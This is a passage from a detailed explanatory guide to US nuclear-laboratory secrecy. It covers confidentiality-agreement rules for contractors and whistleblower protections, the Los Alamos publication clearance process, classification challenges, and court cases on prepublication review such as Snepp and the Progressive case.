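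Agreements "arising out of civil litigation" are outside the definition, so the clause does not restrict the secrecy terms of a settlement when an engineer sues the laboratory for retaliation. This exception does not apply if she accepts severance pay without suing, but the contractor might still argue that it did not *require* her to sign, because she could have refused the money. That argument is weaker when she must sign to keep her job or to receive pay the contractor already owes her.

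The definition also leaves out agreements that staff sign at the request of a federal agency. If the document is a government form, section 743 applies instead. It is less clear whether the definition covers the nondisclosure agreement for staff who help with buying decisions, because a federal rule requires it but the contractor writes it and collects the signatures. A contractor should draft that agreement as if the clause applied.

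Handbooks and spoken instructions are a larger gap, because the clause covers only documents that someone must sign. A contractor's manager who tells his team not to talk to auditors does not violate the clause, but a federal manager who gives the same order could violate the anti-gag law.

### Sections 742 and 743 compared

| | Section 742 | Section 743 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Employees and contractors of an organization that receives federal money | Anyone who signs a government agreement, with a looser rule for non-employees in intelligence work |
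| What the agreement must contain | No set wording, but no restriction on protected reports | The full anti-gag statement |
| Whom the signer may tell | Designated federal investigators and law enforcement | Congress, inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel, and others whom whistleblower laws protect |
| Sanction | No federal money for the organization's contract, grant or cooperative agreement | No federal money to implement or enforce the agreement |

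The sanction in section 742 looks much more severe, but that may make DOE less likely to use it. Under the clause, the government cuts off funds once it determines that the contractor is not complying. DOE would be very reluctant to stop paying the company that looks after the plutonium at Los Alamos over a badly drafted hiring form. The contracting officer is more likely to ask for a corrected form.

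An employee who signs has little reason to expect strong enforcement from DOE, given its record on retaliation. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that DOE had issued only two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. Laboratory employees cannot enforce section 742 themselves because it gives them no right to sue, but they can send a copy of the agreement to the contracting officer or to DOE's inspector general.

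### Reports that section 742 does not protect

Section 742 does not cover reports to members of Congress, state regulators, private lawyers or journalists. It probably does not cover reports to the DOE contracting officer either, since that official manages the contract and is not an investigator. It covers only reports of fraud, waste or abuse, so an agreement that bars staff from reporting a safety hazard violates it only if the hazard also involves one of those.

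Section 4712, the whistleblower law for contractors' employees, fills the gaps for reports to Congress or contract managers and reports about safety hazards, but only after an employer has retaliated. No agreement can waive its protection. If Triad fired a physicist for telling a senator about gross waste on its contract, Triad could not defend itself by citing a confidentiality agreement in which she had promised not to talk to Congress.

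She would have three years from the retaliation to complain to the inspector general. If DOE denied her relief or made no decision within 210 days, she could generally sue Triad. Triad could not defend firing her by saying that a DOE official had suggested it, unless the official had the authority to order the firing and left Triad no choice.

But this remedy helps only employees who speak up. An employee who believes her agreement forbids her to call a senator may never do so, and then she has no retaliation to complain about. A contractor can comply with section 742 and still leave its staff with a false idea of what they may report.

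Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is also not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, including a state official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer there to a policy that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees under the act from the employee who signed.

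Neither section 742 nor section 4712 protects disclosures to the press, so a contractor can generally forbid staff to give journalists its confidential business information. But it cannot ban all staff contact with the press, because labor law protects most private-sector employees, other than supervisors, when they discuss their pay and working conditions with journalists.

### Known cases

There seems to be no public finding that a DOE laboratory contractor violated section 742 or its clause. This is weak evidence that contractors' agreements comply, because contracting officers did not have to examine the agreements and the audits that Grassley prompted did not have to cover them.

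The best-known case of a federal contractor gagging its staff involved KBR, a Houston engineering company with large military contracts. KBR had witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement agreeing not to discuss the interview or its subject without the legal department's approval. In the statement, KBR warned them that they could lose their jobs for breaking this rule.

In April 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KBR $130,000 over the wording of a statement the company had staff sign. The commission said the wording violated a securities rule against impeding reports to the commission, though it had found no employee whom the statement had kept from reporting and no instance of KBR enforcing it. KBR settled without admitting or denying the findings, and rewrote the statement so that staff could report possible violations to any federal agency without asking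 permission or telling the company.

KBR's old statement would very probably also fail clause 52.203-19, because it required a witness to overbilling to get a company lawyer's approval before calling an inspector general. Companies can also violate the clause with milder language. Inside Government Contracts' *New FAR Rule* (2017) warned when the clause was new that a contractor could lose its eligibility because it used standard confidentiality terms.

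### Rewriting an overbroad clause

Suppose a laboratory contractor's hiring agreement contains this paragraph, invented here but ordinary in style:

> Employee will not disclose any information about the Laboratory's operations, finances, personnel or internal investigations to anyone outside the Company without the General Counsel's written approval. Employee will notify the General Counsel immediately of any contact with a government agency.

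The first sentence fails because it covers evidence of fraud and makes no exception for investigators. The second does not forbid reports, but it would make a whistleblower identify herself to her employer, which is probably also a restriction.

Adding "except as permitted by law" would be a poor repair, because an employee would need to know the law to understand what she may do. A better version narrows the secrets and names the people she can tell:

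> I will not disclose the Company's trade secrets, unpublished inventions, or confidential bids and prices outside the Company, except as my work requires or as described below. Nothing in this agreement or in any Company policy limits my right to report suspected fraud, waste, abuse, lawbreaking, or danger to health or safety to an inspector general, law enforcement, a federal official who oversees the Company's contract, the Government Accountability Office, Congress, or a court. I do not have to get the Company's permission to make a report or tell the Company about it. I will share classified information only by a secure route and with people who may lawfully receive it. I am not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including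 one in a court filing made under seal.

Section 742 requires only the parts of the second paragraph on reporting fraud, waste and abuse to inspectors general and law enforcement. The additional recipients and subjects bring the agreement closer to section 4712, and the last paragraph gives the trade secret notice. The reference to "any Company policy" deals with handbooks, which the FAR clause does not cover.

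The contractor should repeat the second paragraph in its investigation notices and severance agreements. A severance agreement often replaces all earlier agreements, so an employee who signs one could lose the exception in her hiring agreement. Besides rewriting the form for new hires, the contractor has to notify current staff that the old restrictions on reporting no longer apply. The FAR clause does not require it to tell former employees, but it would be sensible to write to them too.

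## Getting a laboratory paper cleared for release

In publication review, a laboratory checks that a paper complies with the agreements in the earlier sections before anyone outside can read it. At Los Alamos, an author submits her paper through an online system called RASSTI, the Review and Approval System for Scientific and Technical Information. A derivative classifier and a manager each approve it. The laboratory's Classification Office then decides whether it can be released and gives it a release number.

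### The rules in force

The main regulation is 10 CFR Part 1045. Under the July 2026 eCFR text, anyone who wants to publish something that may contain Restricted Data must first send it to DOE's Office of Classification or to an official with delegated authority.

The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), usually cited as Order 475.2B, also covers national security information. It applies to laboratory contractors through requirements in their contracts. DOE's catalog entry for the order, *DOE O 475.2B, Identifying Classified Information* (Nelson-Burns, 2014), lists it as current. Some of the order's cross-references are out of date because DOE rewrote part 1045 in December 2018 and renumbered its sections.

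The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule from May, would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless DOE extended it. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, because of public objections. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a companion proposal remained open, so DOE could still add an expiry date later.

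### Full review or the shorter route

The author first has to work out whether her paper falls in a classified subject area. UCOR, the company that cleans up DOE's Oak Ridge site, defines such an area in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* as any area for which classification guidance exists. A paper in such an area needs review even if nothing in it is classified.

A researcher usually cannot look up the classification guides herself. Only derivative classifiers may keep them, because applying them takes difficult judgment, according to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018). Other staff can see extracts that contain the broad guidance. Managers are responsible for telling staff which aspects of their work are classified, so asking a manager is the quickest way to find out.

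Training slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory state that the Classification Office must process all scientific and technical information meant for the public before the author submits it to a journal. The handbook makes one exception, for work in a "designated unclassified subject area", a field the laboratory has already identified as unclassified. Those papers still go through RASSTI but skip the Classification Office.

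The author chooses between this route and a full review on the RASSTI form. She should check the laboratory's manual of designated areas first, because the shorter route skips a stage. The entire paper has to fall within the designated areas. A paper on ordinary fluid dynamics might qualify, but not if it includes a comparison with a weapons code.

### Choosing a derivative classifier

For a full review, the author needs a derivative classifier whose written authority covers her subject. A manager nominates each classifier, and the laboratory's Classification Officer appoints those who pass a training course and a test. Classifiers must hold a Q clearance, the higher of DOE's two clearances, and pass the test again every two years. At Los Alamos they are almost always senior staff with a background in physical science or engineering, so an author in a newer field, such as machine learning,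 may have fewer people to choose from.

The classifier compares the paper with DOE's classification guides, topic by topic, and considers how someone could use the information and what a reader could infer from it. The classifier cannot assume that information is unclassified just because the guides do not mention it. If two topics fit equally well but give different classification levels, the classifier applies the stricter one until someone resolves the conflict.

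Order 475.2B forbids penalizing a classifier for a wrong decision if he stayed within his authority and read the guidance reasonably. Sinkula adds that classifying something too highly is also an error. Releasing a secret would probably still have worse consequences for him than withholding a harmless paragraph, so an author can expect him to be careful, even though the rules give him no reason to be overcautious.

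An author can save time by choosing a classifier trained in the paper's technology and talking to them before writing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* explains that information that is unclassified for one technology may be classified for another, and that each classifier is trained only in particular technologies. In Del Mauro's profile of Diana Hollis, the Classification Officer at Los Alamos, Hollis urges staff to bring questions "early and often".

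### The form and the manager's approval

Templeton (2021), in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*, explains the form to authors at one Los Alamos research center. An author enters her co-authors, the title and the intended outlet, and states whether the work is patentable, who paid for it and whether it came from a research agreement with a company. She then uploads the paper and names a derivative classifier and a "responsible line manager", who must be different people.

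A line manager who knows the project and its sponsor reads the paper, and so does a classifier who knows the classification guides. The two are not fully independent, because line managers nominate the classifiers.

Small mistakes on the form can cause delays:

- The title must match the uploaded paper exactly.
- The list of authors must match too. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What can I do in RASSTI if I have a very long* list of authors lets a paper with more than 15 co-authors use a shortened list, but the submitter should add a note that the library has agreed to it.
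- The sample answers in Templeton's guide suit that center's own web articles. A physicist with a new device should not copy the "no" under "patentable".

Templeton advises authors to email the paper and the deadline directly to both reviewers instead of relying on the automatic notice. RASSTI messages the author after each approval, so she can tell who still has the paper. If a reviewer is away, she can replace him without starting again (Cain 2020, *How do I change my DC or RLM after I have submitted*).

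An author should not upload a draft to the unclassified system if it might contain classified information. *Can I access a RASSTI record if I was not the original submitter* (Sacks, 2022) refers to "yellow" and "red" versions of the system. Yellow is the laboratory's name for its unclassified internal network, and red is its name for the classified one. Until someone has reviewed such a draft, the author must mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest classification level it might contain.

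### Checks the classifier does not make

A derivative classifier's approval covers classification and little else. The handbook expressly bars classifiers from reviewing papers for export control or personal information. The author therefore has to make sure that the right people settle several other questions:

| Question | Who decides | Main rules | How to avoid delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain unclassified controlled nuclear information? | A DOE-authorized Reviewing Official | 10 CFR part 1017 and DOE Order 471.1B | Choose a classifier who is also a Reviewing Official |
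| Does it contain other controlled unclassified information? | The classifier if a guide covers it, otherwise usually the author, her manager or the program office | DOE Order 471.7 | Settle it with the manager before submitting |
| Do export rules restrict it? | The laboratory's export control staff | Commerce and State Department rules, and 10 CFR part 810 for nuclear technology | Ask before sending a draft to foreign co-authors |
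| Does it disclose an invention? | The laboratory's intellectual property staff | The contractor's invention terms | Report the invention before submitting the paper |
| Does a sponsor or partner have a say? | The sponsor or partner | The funding or research agreement | Ask for written consent early |

The handbook calls most controlled unclassified information "Official Use Only", an older DOE label. The Department of Energy's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Overview* (2021) announced that the government-wide CUI category would replace that label, but authors will still see it on documents.

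The question about inventions can be urgent, because in many countries an inventor who publishes before filing for a patent loses the right to one. Los Alamos staff report inventions through a separate online system. DOE reviews certain nuclear patent applications and can have the government impose a secrecy order on them, so researchers can't avoid classification by filing for a patent.

Other federal agencies and companies also pay for work at the laboratories. If such a project is unclassified, the handbook requires the sponsor to confirm in writing that it involves no classified activities. An author who keeps a copy of that statement can show it to her reviewers.

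### The Classification Office and the release number

Under Order 475.2B, only the Classification Officer or a classifier with specially delegated authority can decide whether to release a full-review paper, so the derivative classifier's approval is not enough. At Los Alamos, the officer or one of the office's analysts makes the decision, and they can overrule the derivative classifier. The author can challenge the result, as the next section explains.

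Cases that no guide covers are likely to be the slowest, because they go to DOE's Office of Classification. Under part 1045, its director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance classifies the information. If the guidance does not, the director has 90 days from receiving the paper to report a new decision. Meanwhile, everyone must protect the paper at the Secret level or higher. An author working on something new should therefore ask about classification months before a conference deadline.

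If the Classification Office approves the paper, it assigns an LA-UR ("Los Alamos unlimited release") number, such as LA-UR-18-21417 for the handbook. The number means that the laboratory has cleared the text for the public, but not that it endorses the author's views or has checked her results, as a standard disclaimer on the cover page states. Clearance is not always final. Los Alamos cleared an article by the political scientist James Doyle and later classified it.

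Los Alamos does not appear to publish how many papers it reviews or how long reviews take, but its release numbers, which seem to start near 20000 each January, allow a rough estimate of volume. The handbook's number dates from February 23, 2018, and Templeton's guide received LA-UR-21-31475 on November 18, 2021. At those rates, the laboratory would have released about 10,000 items in 2018 and 13,000 in 2021, including talks and web articles.

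Sandia's procedure is similar. Its staff must use a formal Information Review for anything going to Congress or to a public, widespread or unknown audience. Approved documents carry a SAND number.

Open-science laboratories seldom work on classified subjects, and their publication systems can be much less burdensome. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's system searches databases for papers already published and emails the authors to ask them to claim their work. It records publications but does not control what staff may publish. Berkeley authors still have to follow export rules and their sponsors' terms.

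### Deposit with DOE

On the RASSTI form, the author also chooses whether to release the document to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which runs public databases of DOE-funded research. The public record for *How to Get an LA-UR*, a 2017 Los Alamos National Laboratory talk, lists the title, a short description, the contract number and the release number.

An author must submit a journal article to RASSTI twice, first as a draft for review and then, after peer review, as the accepted manuscript, the final text before the journal edits it. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory library page, DOE makes the accepted manuscript free to the public, so authors do not have to pay a journal for open access. The page mentions a 12-month delay before the manuscript becomes public, but DOE's 2023 public access plan called for ending such delays.

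The second submission also matters for classification, because referees often ask for more data or a clearer explanation of why a result is important, and the reviewers who cleared the first draft have not seen those additions. The author should point out any technical changes to her classifier.

### Talks, data, code and preprints

"Public release" covers much more than journal articles. UCOR's policy applies to websites, information for Congress and briefings that members of the public attend.

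A preprint needs clearance before the author posts it, because the Los Alamos rule applies to any release, not only journal publication. Emailing a draft to a university co-author who has no security clearance also takes it outside the laboratory's control, so the author should have the draft cleared first.

Speakers submit their slides through RASSTI as a PDF, and any slide added after the review is unreviewed. For a video, the author uploads a written description and arranges for the reviewers to see the recording. In a full review, a classification analyst examines both the description and the recording (Cain 2020, *How can I submit A/V materials for review through RASSTI?*).

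Datasets need review before they go into a public repository. The author can upload a description with a few sample entries but must also give the reviewers access to the full dataset (Cain, 2020, *How can I submit a dataset for review through RASSTI?*). Otherwise, reviewers could miss a problem in data that the samples do not represent.

*Code* gets its own kind of release number at Los Alamos, beginning with LA-CC, and DOE sets special requirements for releasing it. An archived Los Alamos page from about 2009 describes a classification review followed by an intellectual property review. At that time, the laboratory would not commercialize code that included software under the GPL, a common open-source license. It would reconsider only if the author had not yet distributed the code and rewrote it without the GPL software. The details may have changed, but an author should still ask about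 licensing before sharing anything.

Laboratories still release software despite these extra steps. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that nearly 700 of its packages are available to outside users. Idaho National Laboratory advises authors to start the paperwork as soon as they know what a program will do, even if they have barely begun writing it, and to list any outside code it uses. Learning about an open-source license late can force a change of plan.

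Technical emails may also need review, but administrative ones do not. A reply can create a problem that the original message did not have.

### Unclassified facts that are classified together

A classifier who approves every sentence of a paper can still reject the whole. Part 1045 gives two reasons why this can happen.

The first is *association*, in which two or more unclassified facts amount to a classified statement when combined in a specific way. For example, under the regulation, the presence of a particular material at a DOE site is generally unclassified. An article might mention that material in one paragraph and describe a component that the site makes in another. If a reader could conclude from the two paragraphs that the component contains the material, and that fact is classified, the article reveals classified information.

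The second is *compilation*. A large collection of similar unclassified items can be classified because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the collection is complete. An adversary could in principle find each item himself, but an expert who picks out the important ones from thousands saves him the hardest part of the work.

A derivative classifier can classify a document by association if the guides cover the resulting statement, but by compilation only if a guide has a topic for that kind of collection. Otherwise, DOE's Office of Classification decides for Restricted Data, and an official with original classification authority decides for national security information. This limit protects authors, because without it a classifier could reject almost any thorough review article for combining too much information.

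The terms differ outside the nuclear system. The U.S. Air Force's *Laws and Executive Orders Governing Declassification* uses "compilation" for any combination that reveals a new connection, including what DOE calls "association."

An author can avoid some of these problems by telling the classifier what else she has published on the subject and what she plans to publish next. The handbook forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified, so she should not split a classified result across several harmless-looking papers.

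### Why staff may not confirm or deny a leak

The regulation bars comment on both the accuracy and the classification of leaked information. A reader without a clearance may not know whether to believe a diagram on a website, but a weapons physicist who calls it correct would remove that doubt.

The ban also covers false reports because, if staff corrected only those, people could infer from their silence which reports were true. As a result, mistaken claims about nuclear weapons can circulate for years while the people best able to correct them stay silent.

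The rule affects what an author may cite. Sinkula refers staff to a DOE bulletin, GEN-16, that covers reading, saving and citing such material. A laboratory author who cites a leaked report as evidence could suggest that she considers it reliable. If she takes information about a potentially classified subject from a book or website, her paper needs review even though the information is already public, and she should tell the classifier where it came from.

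A document found online may be unclassified even if it has a classification stamp, because the government may have declassified it since or the stamp may have been wrong from the start. If nobody knows its current status, only the agency that produced the document can determine it.

When someone at a conference asks a laboratory researcher about a leak, her safest answer is that she does not comment on such reports, and she should say this whether the report is true or false.

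### A machine-learning paper trained on weapons simulations

Suppose a Los Alamos researcher trains a neural network to imitate a weapons simulation, so that designers can get an approximate answer in seconds instead of days. She wants to publish the training method, the data and the results. The reviewers could reach a different answer for each part:

| Part of the work | Likely answer | Reason |
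|---|---|---|
| Training method | Release | Part 1045 treats mathematics and basic science as generally unclassified |
| Test on a textbook physics problem | Release | It uses no weapons data |
| Simulation data | Withhold | Weapon designs, and material properties useful mainly for weapons, are generally Restricted Data |
| Accuracy on the weapons problem | Uncertain | An overall error rate may reveal little, but a graph with physical units may reveal a great deal |
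| Trained network | Probably withhold | Someone could use it to reproduce the simulation's results |
| Source code without the trained network | Possibly release | The names and ranges of the inputs could still reveal what designers care about |

Even if each simulation run were unclassified, a dataset of thousands of runs that cover every important combination of conditions could be classified as a compilation. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information, so the reviewers also have to consider what a user could learn by querying the trained network, even though it contains no readable records.

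Before writing, the researcher should ask a classifier with weapons expertise which parts of her work she might publish. If he does not understand neural networks, he can consult another classifier who does. The researcher and the classifiers might agree that the paper will demonstrate the method on the textbook problem and not mention weapons. The paper would then be less impressive, because readers would not learn that the method works on a much harder problem.

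If she wants to include the weapons results, she should write the draft on a classified computer. She may then delete the sensitive parts to make an unclassified version, which a derivative classifier must confirm is unclassified. This is easier before the classified version is final. After that, an unclassified version needs a second review by a derivative declassifier, and at Los Alamos only the Classification Office's analysts have that authority.

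Deleting text from the file does not make the file safe to copy to an unclassified computer. Most word processors keep traces of deleted material, so under the handbook the file counts as classified until a DOE-approved program has cleaned it.

The unclassified version then goes through RASSTI for full review. If no guide covers networks trained on weapons data, the 30-day and 90-day limits apply. The researcher can put the withheld results in a classified addendum for cleared colleagues who need them, and leave the method in the unclassified version for everyone else. Part 1045 recommends an addendum when it would let the public see more of the work.

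### An unauthorized classifier at Los Alamos

The procedure depends on an authorized person signing. In June 2021, someone complained anonymously to the Department of Energy's inspector general that a Triad employee at Los Alamos had impersonated a derivative classifier for more than a year. The inspector general's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) confirmed that the employee had reviewed and marked documents without authority.

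The laboratory had already investigated and found five such documents. Authorized classifiers reviewed them again and agreed with the employee's decisions on all five, and no information had leaked.

"Impersonated" was probably too strong. The employee told investigators that a manager had shown them an unofficial list of classifiers with their name on it. The employee had also taken a course called "Email Derivative Classifier" and thought it qualified them to review any document, though it covered only email. The National Nuclear Security Administration accepted that the employee had made an honest mistake.

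The laboratory's records made the mistake easier to make. Some divisions kept their own lists because they thought they could maintain them better than the Classification Office. As of October 2020, the list on the official website had not changed for nine months. The Classification Office had a newer system that updated instantly, but links in the laboratory's policy and handbook led to the old one until December. Staff could also skip the material in the annual security course and go straight to the test, which had no question on how to find an authorized classifier.

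Staff shortages made matters worse. A DOE evaluation in 2017 found too few people to train and keep track of the classifiers, and a second in 2019 found that the problem remained. That year, according to Del Mauro, Hollis was about to retire and warned senior managers that the laboratory was losing classification experts faster than it could replace them. Managers put her in charge of the office, and by August 2021 DOE considered its staffing sufficient.

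The failure was less likely to affect papers meant for the public. Authors using RASSTI can choose only authorized classifiers, and in a full review the Classification Office also reads the paper. The five documents were internal and had gone through neither RASSTI nor ROSY, the laboratory's review system for internal documents. The laboratory's annual check of classification decisions also left out many internal documents, so it mostly covered the documents least likely to have this problem.

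The inspector general made four recommendations, and managers accepted them all. The laboratory told staff to rely only on the official list and stopped them from skipping to the end of the course. It was also considering adding a test question on how to find an authorized classifier and planned to include more internal documents in its annual check by the end of September 2022.

Authors often reuse text from internal reports, but an "unclassified" marking on a report does not clear its text for public release. UCOR requires a separate review before release even for material already marked unclassified. A Los Alamos author should likewise submit reused text with the rest of her paper and tell her classifier which report it came from.

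## Contesting a refusal or a late classification

An author whose paper the laboratory refuses to clear can revise it, ask which guidance the reviewers applied, challenge the classification formally, or go to court. Revising is usually quickest, especially if the objection is to a single number or the units on a graph. If the objection came from the export control staff or an industrial partner, the author has to settle it with them, because the procedures for challenging a classification do not cover such objections.

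A researcher whose paper is refused on classification grounds should ask the Classification Office which passage is the problem, which guide topic covers it, and whether it is Restricted Data or national security information, since the category determines where she can appeal. The answer may itself be classified, so they should talk in a secure room. If she doubts that the laboratory has understood DOE's policy, she can write to the director of DOE's Office of Classification. A DOE regulation lets anyone send the director questions.

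### Challenging national security information

Executive Order 13526 encourages people who lawfully hold classified information to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong, and forbids retribution against those who do. Under ISOO's directive on the order, the challenge must be in writing, but the challenger need only ask why the information is classified, or why it is classified at that level.

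DOE then has 60 days to answer or tell her when it will. If 120 days pass without a decision, she can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. If DOE rejects her challenge, she can appeal within the department, and then to the panel if she loses or hears nothing for 90 days. She has 60 days to file with the panel. The panel can overrule DOE, although the Secretary of Energy may ask the president to reverse the panel's decision.

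An agency does not have to process a challenge to information that someone has challenged in the past two years or that is already the subject of a lawsuit, so a challenge should normally come before a lawsuit. The order also excludes from these challenges any document that an author must submit for prepublication review under a nondisclosure agreement. A Form 4414 signer with a book manuscript therefore has to use that review's own appeal process.

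### Challenging Restricted Data

The interagency panel cannot review DOE's appeal decisions on Restricted Data (RD) because the Atomic Energy Act governs that category, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The code's section *How are challenges to the classification and declassification of RD* sets out a separate procedure, which lets anyone with access to RD use their agency's process or write directly to the director of the Office of Classification at any time.

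An agency that receives a challenge has 60 days to give an initial response. If the response does not satisfy the challenger, or if none has come after 180 days, she can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification. Her last appeal is to the director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. Both directors work for DOE, so nobody outside the department makes the final decision. The rule forbids retribution but sets no deadline for deciding the appeals.

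In her challenge, she should state whether she thinks the classifier misread the guide or the guide itself is wrong. Agencies can generally settle only the first kind of dispute and must forward the second to the Office of Classification. If her result is new but belongs to a field DOE has already declassified, she should collect published work that contains it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, the director can classify new information in such a field, but not if it has spread widely in the open literature.

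A former employee who no longer has access cannot use this procedure, but she can propose that DOE declassify the information, as any member of the public can.

### Prepublication review for people with intelligence access

The Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process* applies for life to everyone whose access to classified intelligence DOE sponsors or once sponsored. It covers what they write in a personal capacity, while laboratories review their official papers.

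They must submit anything they intend to show to someone without their access if a fully informed person with that access might reasonably think it contains or derives from classified intelligence. This can include novels, résumés, book reviews and social media posts. A cookbook is exempt if it contains nothing about the author's DOE or intelligence work and nothing she learned through it.

The author sends her text to DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence with its title, intended outlet and any deadline. If she names current or former DOE colleagues, she also needs their written approval. The office accepts only a complete, final text. This is awkward for a book because she cannot show covered material to an uncleared editor before the review, and she should expect to resubmit the text if the editor later asks for substantial changes.

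DOE advises authors to allow 30 days for review, or 90 for longer works. Each outside agency it consults has 15 days to respond, which can extend the review. If DOE refuses, it identifies the passages that led to the refusal, and the author has 60 days to appeal.

Reviews can take much longer when several agencies are involved. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence specialist, visited China nine times in the 1990s, mostly after he retired in 1993, and wrote a 506-page manuscript about the country's nuclear weapons program. In May 2000 a caller complained on his behalf that the delay amounted to a refusal. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2000) replied that the manuscript was long, highly technical and sensitive, and the review was continuing.

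Stillman sued in 2001. He had signed several agreements requiring review, some of them for government roles he took on after leaving the laboratory (Sullivan, 2007, *Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the judge let the CIA block 23 sections, about 15 percent of the manuscript.

The government also kept the disputed passages from Stillman's lawyer, which made the classification hard to contest in court. In 2002 the same judge ruled that this violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. The appeals court reversed the ruling in 2003 and told the judge to try first to decide the classification question without the lawyer's help.

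### What courts let the government block

In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court enforced the secrecy agreement of Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who was writing about the agency. The court let the CIA block publication of classified information, but not of information that was unclassified or already public. The CIA had to respond to a submission within 30 days. Marchetti could ask a court to review a refusal, but the judge could check only whether the information was classified and unpublished, not whether it deserved to be classified.

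Later courts narrowed the exception for public information. In *Wilson et al v. McConnell et al* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let the CIA stop its former officer Valerie Plame Wilson from publishing details of her service before 2002. The court ruled this way because the agency itself had not disclosed the details, even though she and a member of Congress had.

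The harshest precedent for authors is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. For purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. The Supreme Court still gave the government all of his profits, by six votes to three. It reasoned that Snepp had held a position of trust and broken an express promise to submit his writing. It also reasoned that review would fail if each author could decide alone what was harmless. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought the promise existed to protect classified information, and Snepp's profits did not come from any.

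*McGehee v. Casey* (1983) gave authors who do submit their work a better standard of court review. Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, had written an article accusing the agency of spreading disinformation about El Salvador. The appeals court in Washington upheld the CIA's deletions, but ruled that judges must decide for themselves whether information is properly classified, and that the CIA must explain specifically how each deletion relates to the reason for secrecy. Judges still defer to the agency if its explanation is detailed and plausible.

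In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials challenged four agencies' review systems as a whole, arguing that the rules were too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion. The agencies were the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whose rules are very similar, according to ClearanceJobs' *Former CIA Operations Officer Says DoD Prepublication Review Taking Too Long* (2021). The appeals court followed *Snepp*, found the systems reasonable, and upheld the dismissal of the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022. An author can still contest an agency's handling of a particular manuscript.

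### How far these cases reach someone who signed only SF 312

The main holding of *Marchetti* applies to a physicist who has signed only SF 312. Like Marchetti, she promised not to reveal classified information, so a court could stop her from publishing it. She could cite *McGehee* to argue that the judge must examine whether the information is properly classified, although that ruling binds only federal courts in Washington, D.C.

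*Snepp* should not entitle the government to her earnings from a harmless book, because SF 312 has no prepublication review clause and its royalties paragraph does not cover unclassified writing. A footnote in *Snepp*, which concerned only the CIA's own employees, suggests that the agency could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without an express agreement, and a government lawyer might cite it. *Edgar* upheld existing review systems without extending them to anyone else, so it does not help the government either.

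The First Amendment restrains the government, so it would rarely help a researcher if a private laboratory contractor blocked publication of her paper to protect a partner's data. She would have a stronger constitutional argument if the contractor were applying DOE's classification rules.

### Restricted Data held by someone who signed nothing

The government can try to stop people from publishing Restricted Data even if they never signed a nondisclosure agreement. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said he had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to DOE plants.

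The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help another country. The act also lets courts issue injunctions. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the First Amendment barred the government from stopping publication in advance.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publishing a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country build the bomb sooner. He said the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971, because those papers were historical and no statute had authorized an injunction against them.

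The government dropped the case that September, after a Madison newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the decision is a weak precedent, but the statute still applies.

### James Doyle's article

James Doyle, a political scientist, joined Los Alamos in 1997 and studied ways to verify cuts in nuclear arsenals. He had a Q clearance, had access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs, and had trained as a classifier. In his spare time he wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", calling nuclear deterrence a myth and supporting President Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014) reconstructed what happened next.

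Laboratory rules did not require Doyle to submit private work, but he submitted the article anyway. By his account, Diana Hollis, who later became the laboratory's Classification Officer, cleared it on January 29, 2013. The journal *Survival* put it online on February 1.

On February 6, managers asked Doyle for copies of everything he had published, and two security officers told him that the article contained classified information. The next day, three derivative classifiers told Daniel Gerth, then the chief classification officer, that they had found nothing secret in it. Gerth overruled them. Officials have never said publicly which passage was classified, but the Center for Public Integrity (2015) concluded that it was most likely a passing reference to Israel's nuclear arsenal, which the US government does not acknowledge.

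Doyle had worked on drafts at home, so the laboratory told him to bring in his home computer for security staff to purge. He refused, then complied when officials said he would lose a day's pay for each day he continued to refuse. The laboratory put him on unpaid leave for a day, suspended his Q clearance for a month and canceled his work travel. It then withdrew his intelligence access. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, said Doyle could have appealed a revocation of that access but could not appeal the laboratory's decision to stop sponsoring it.

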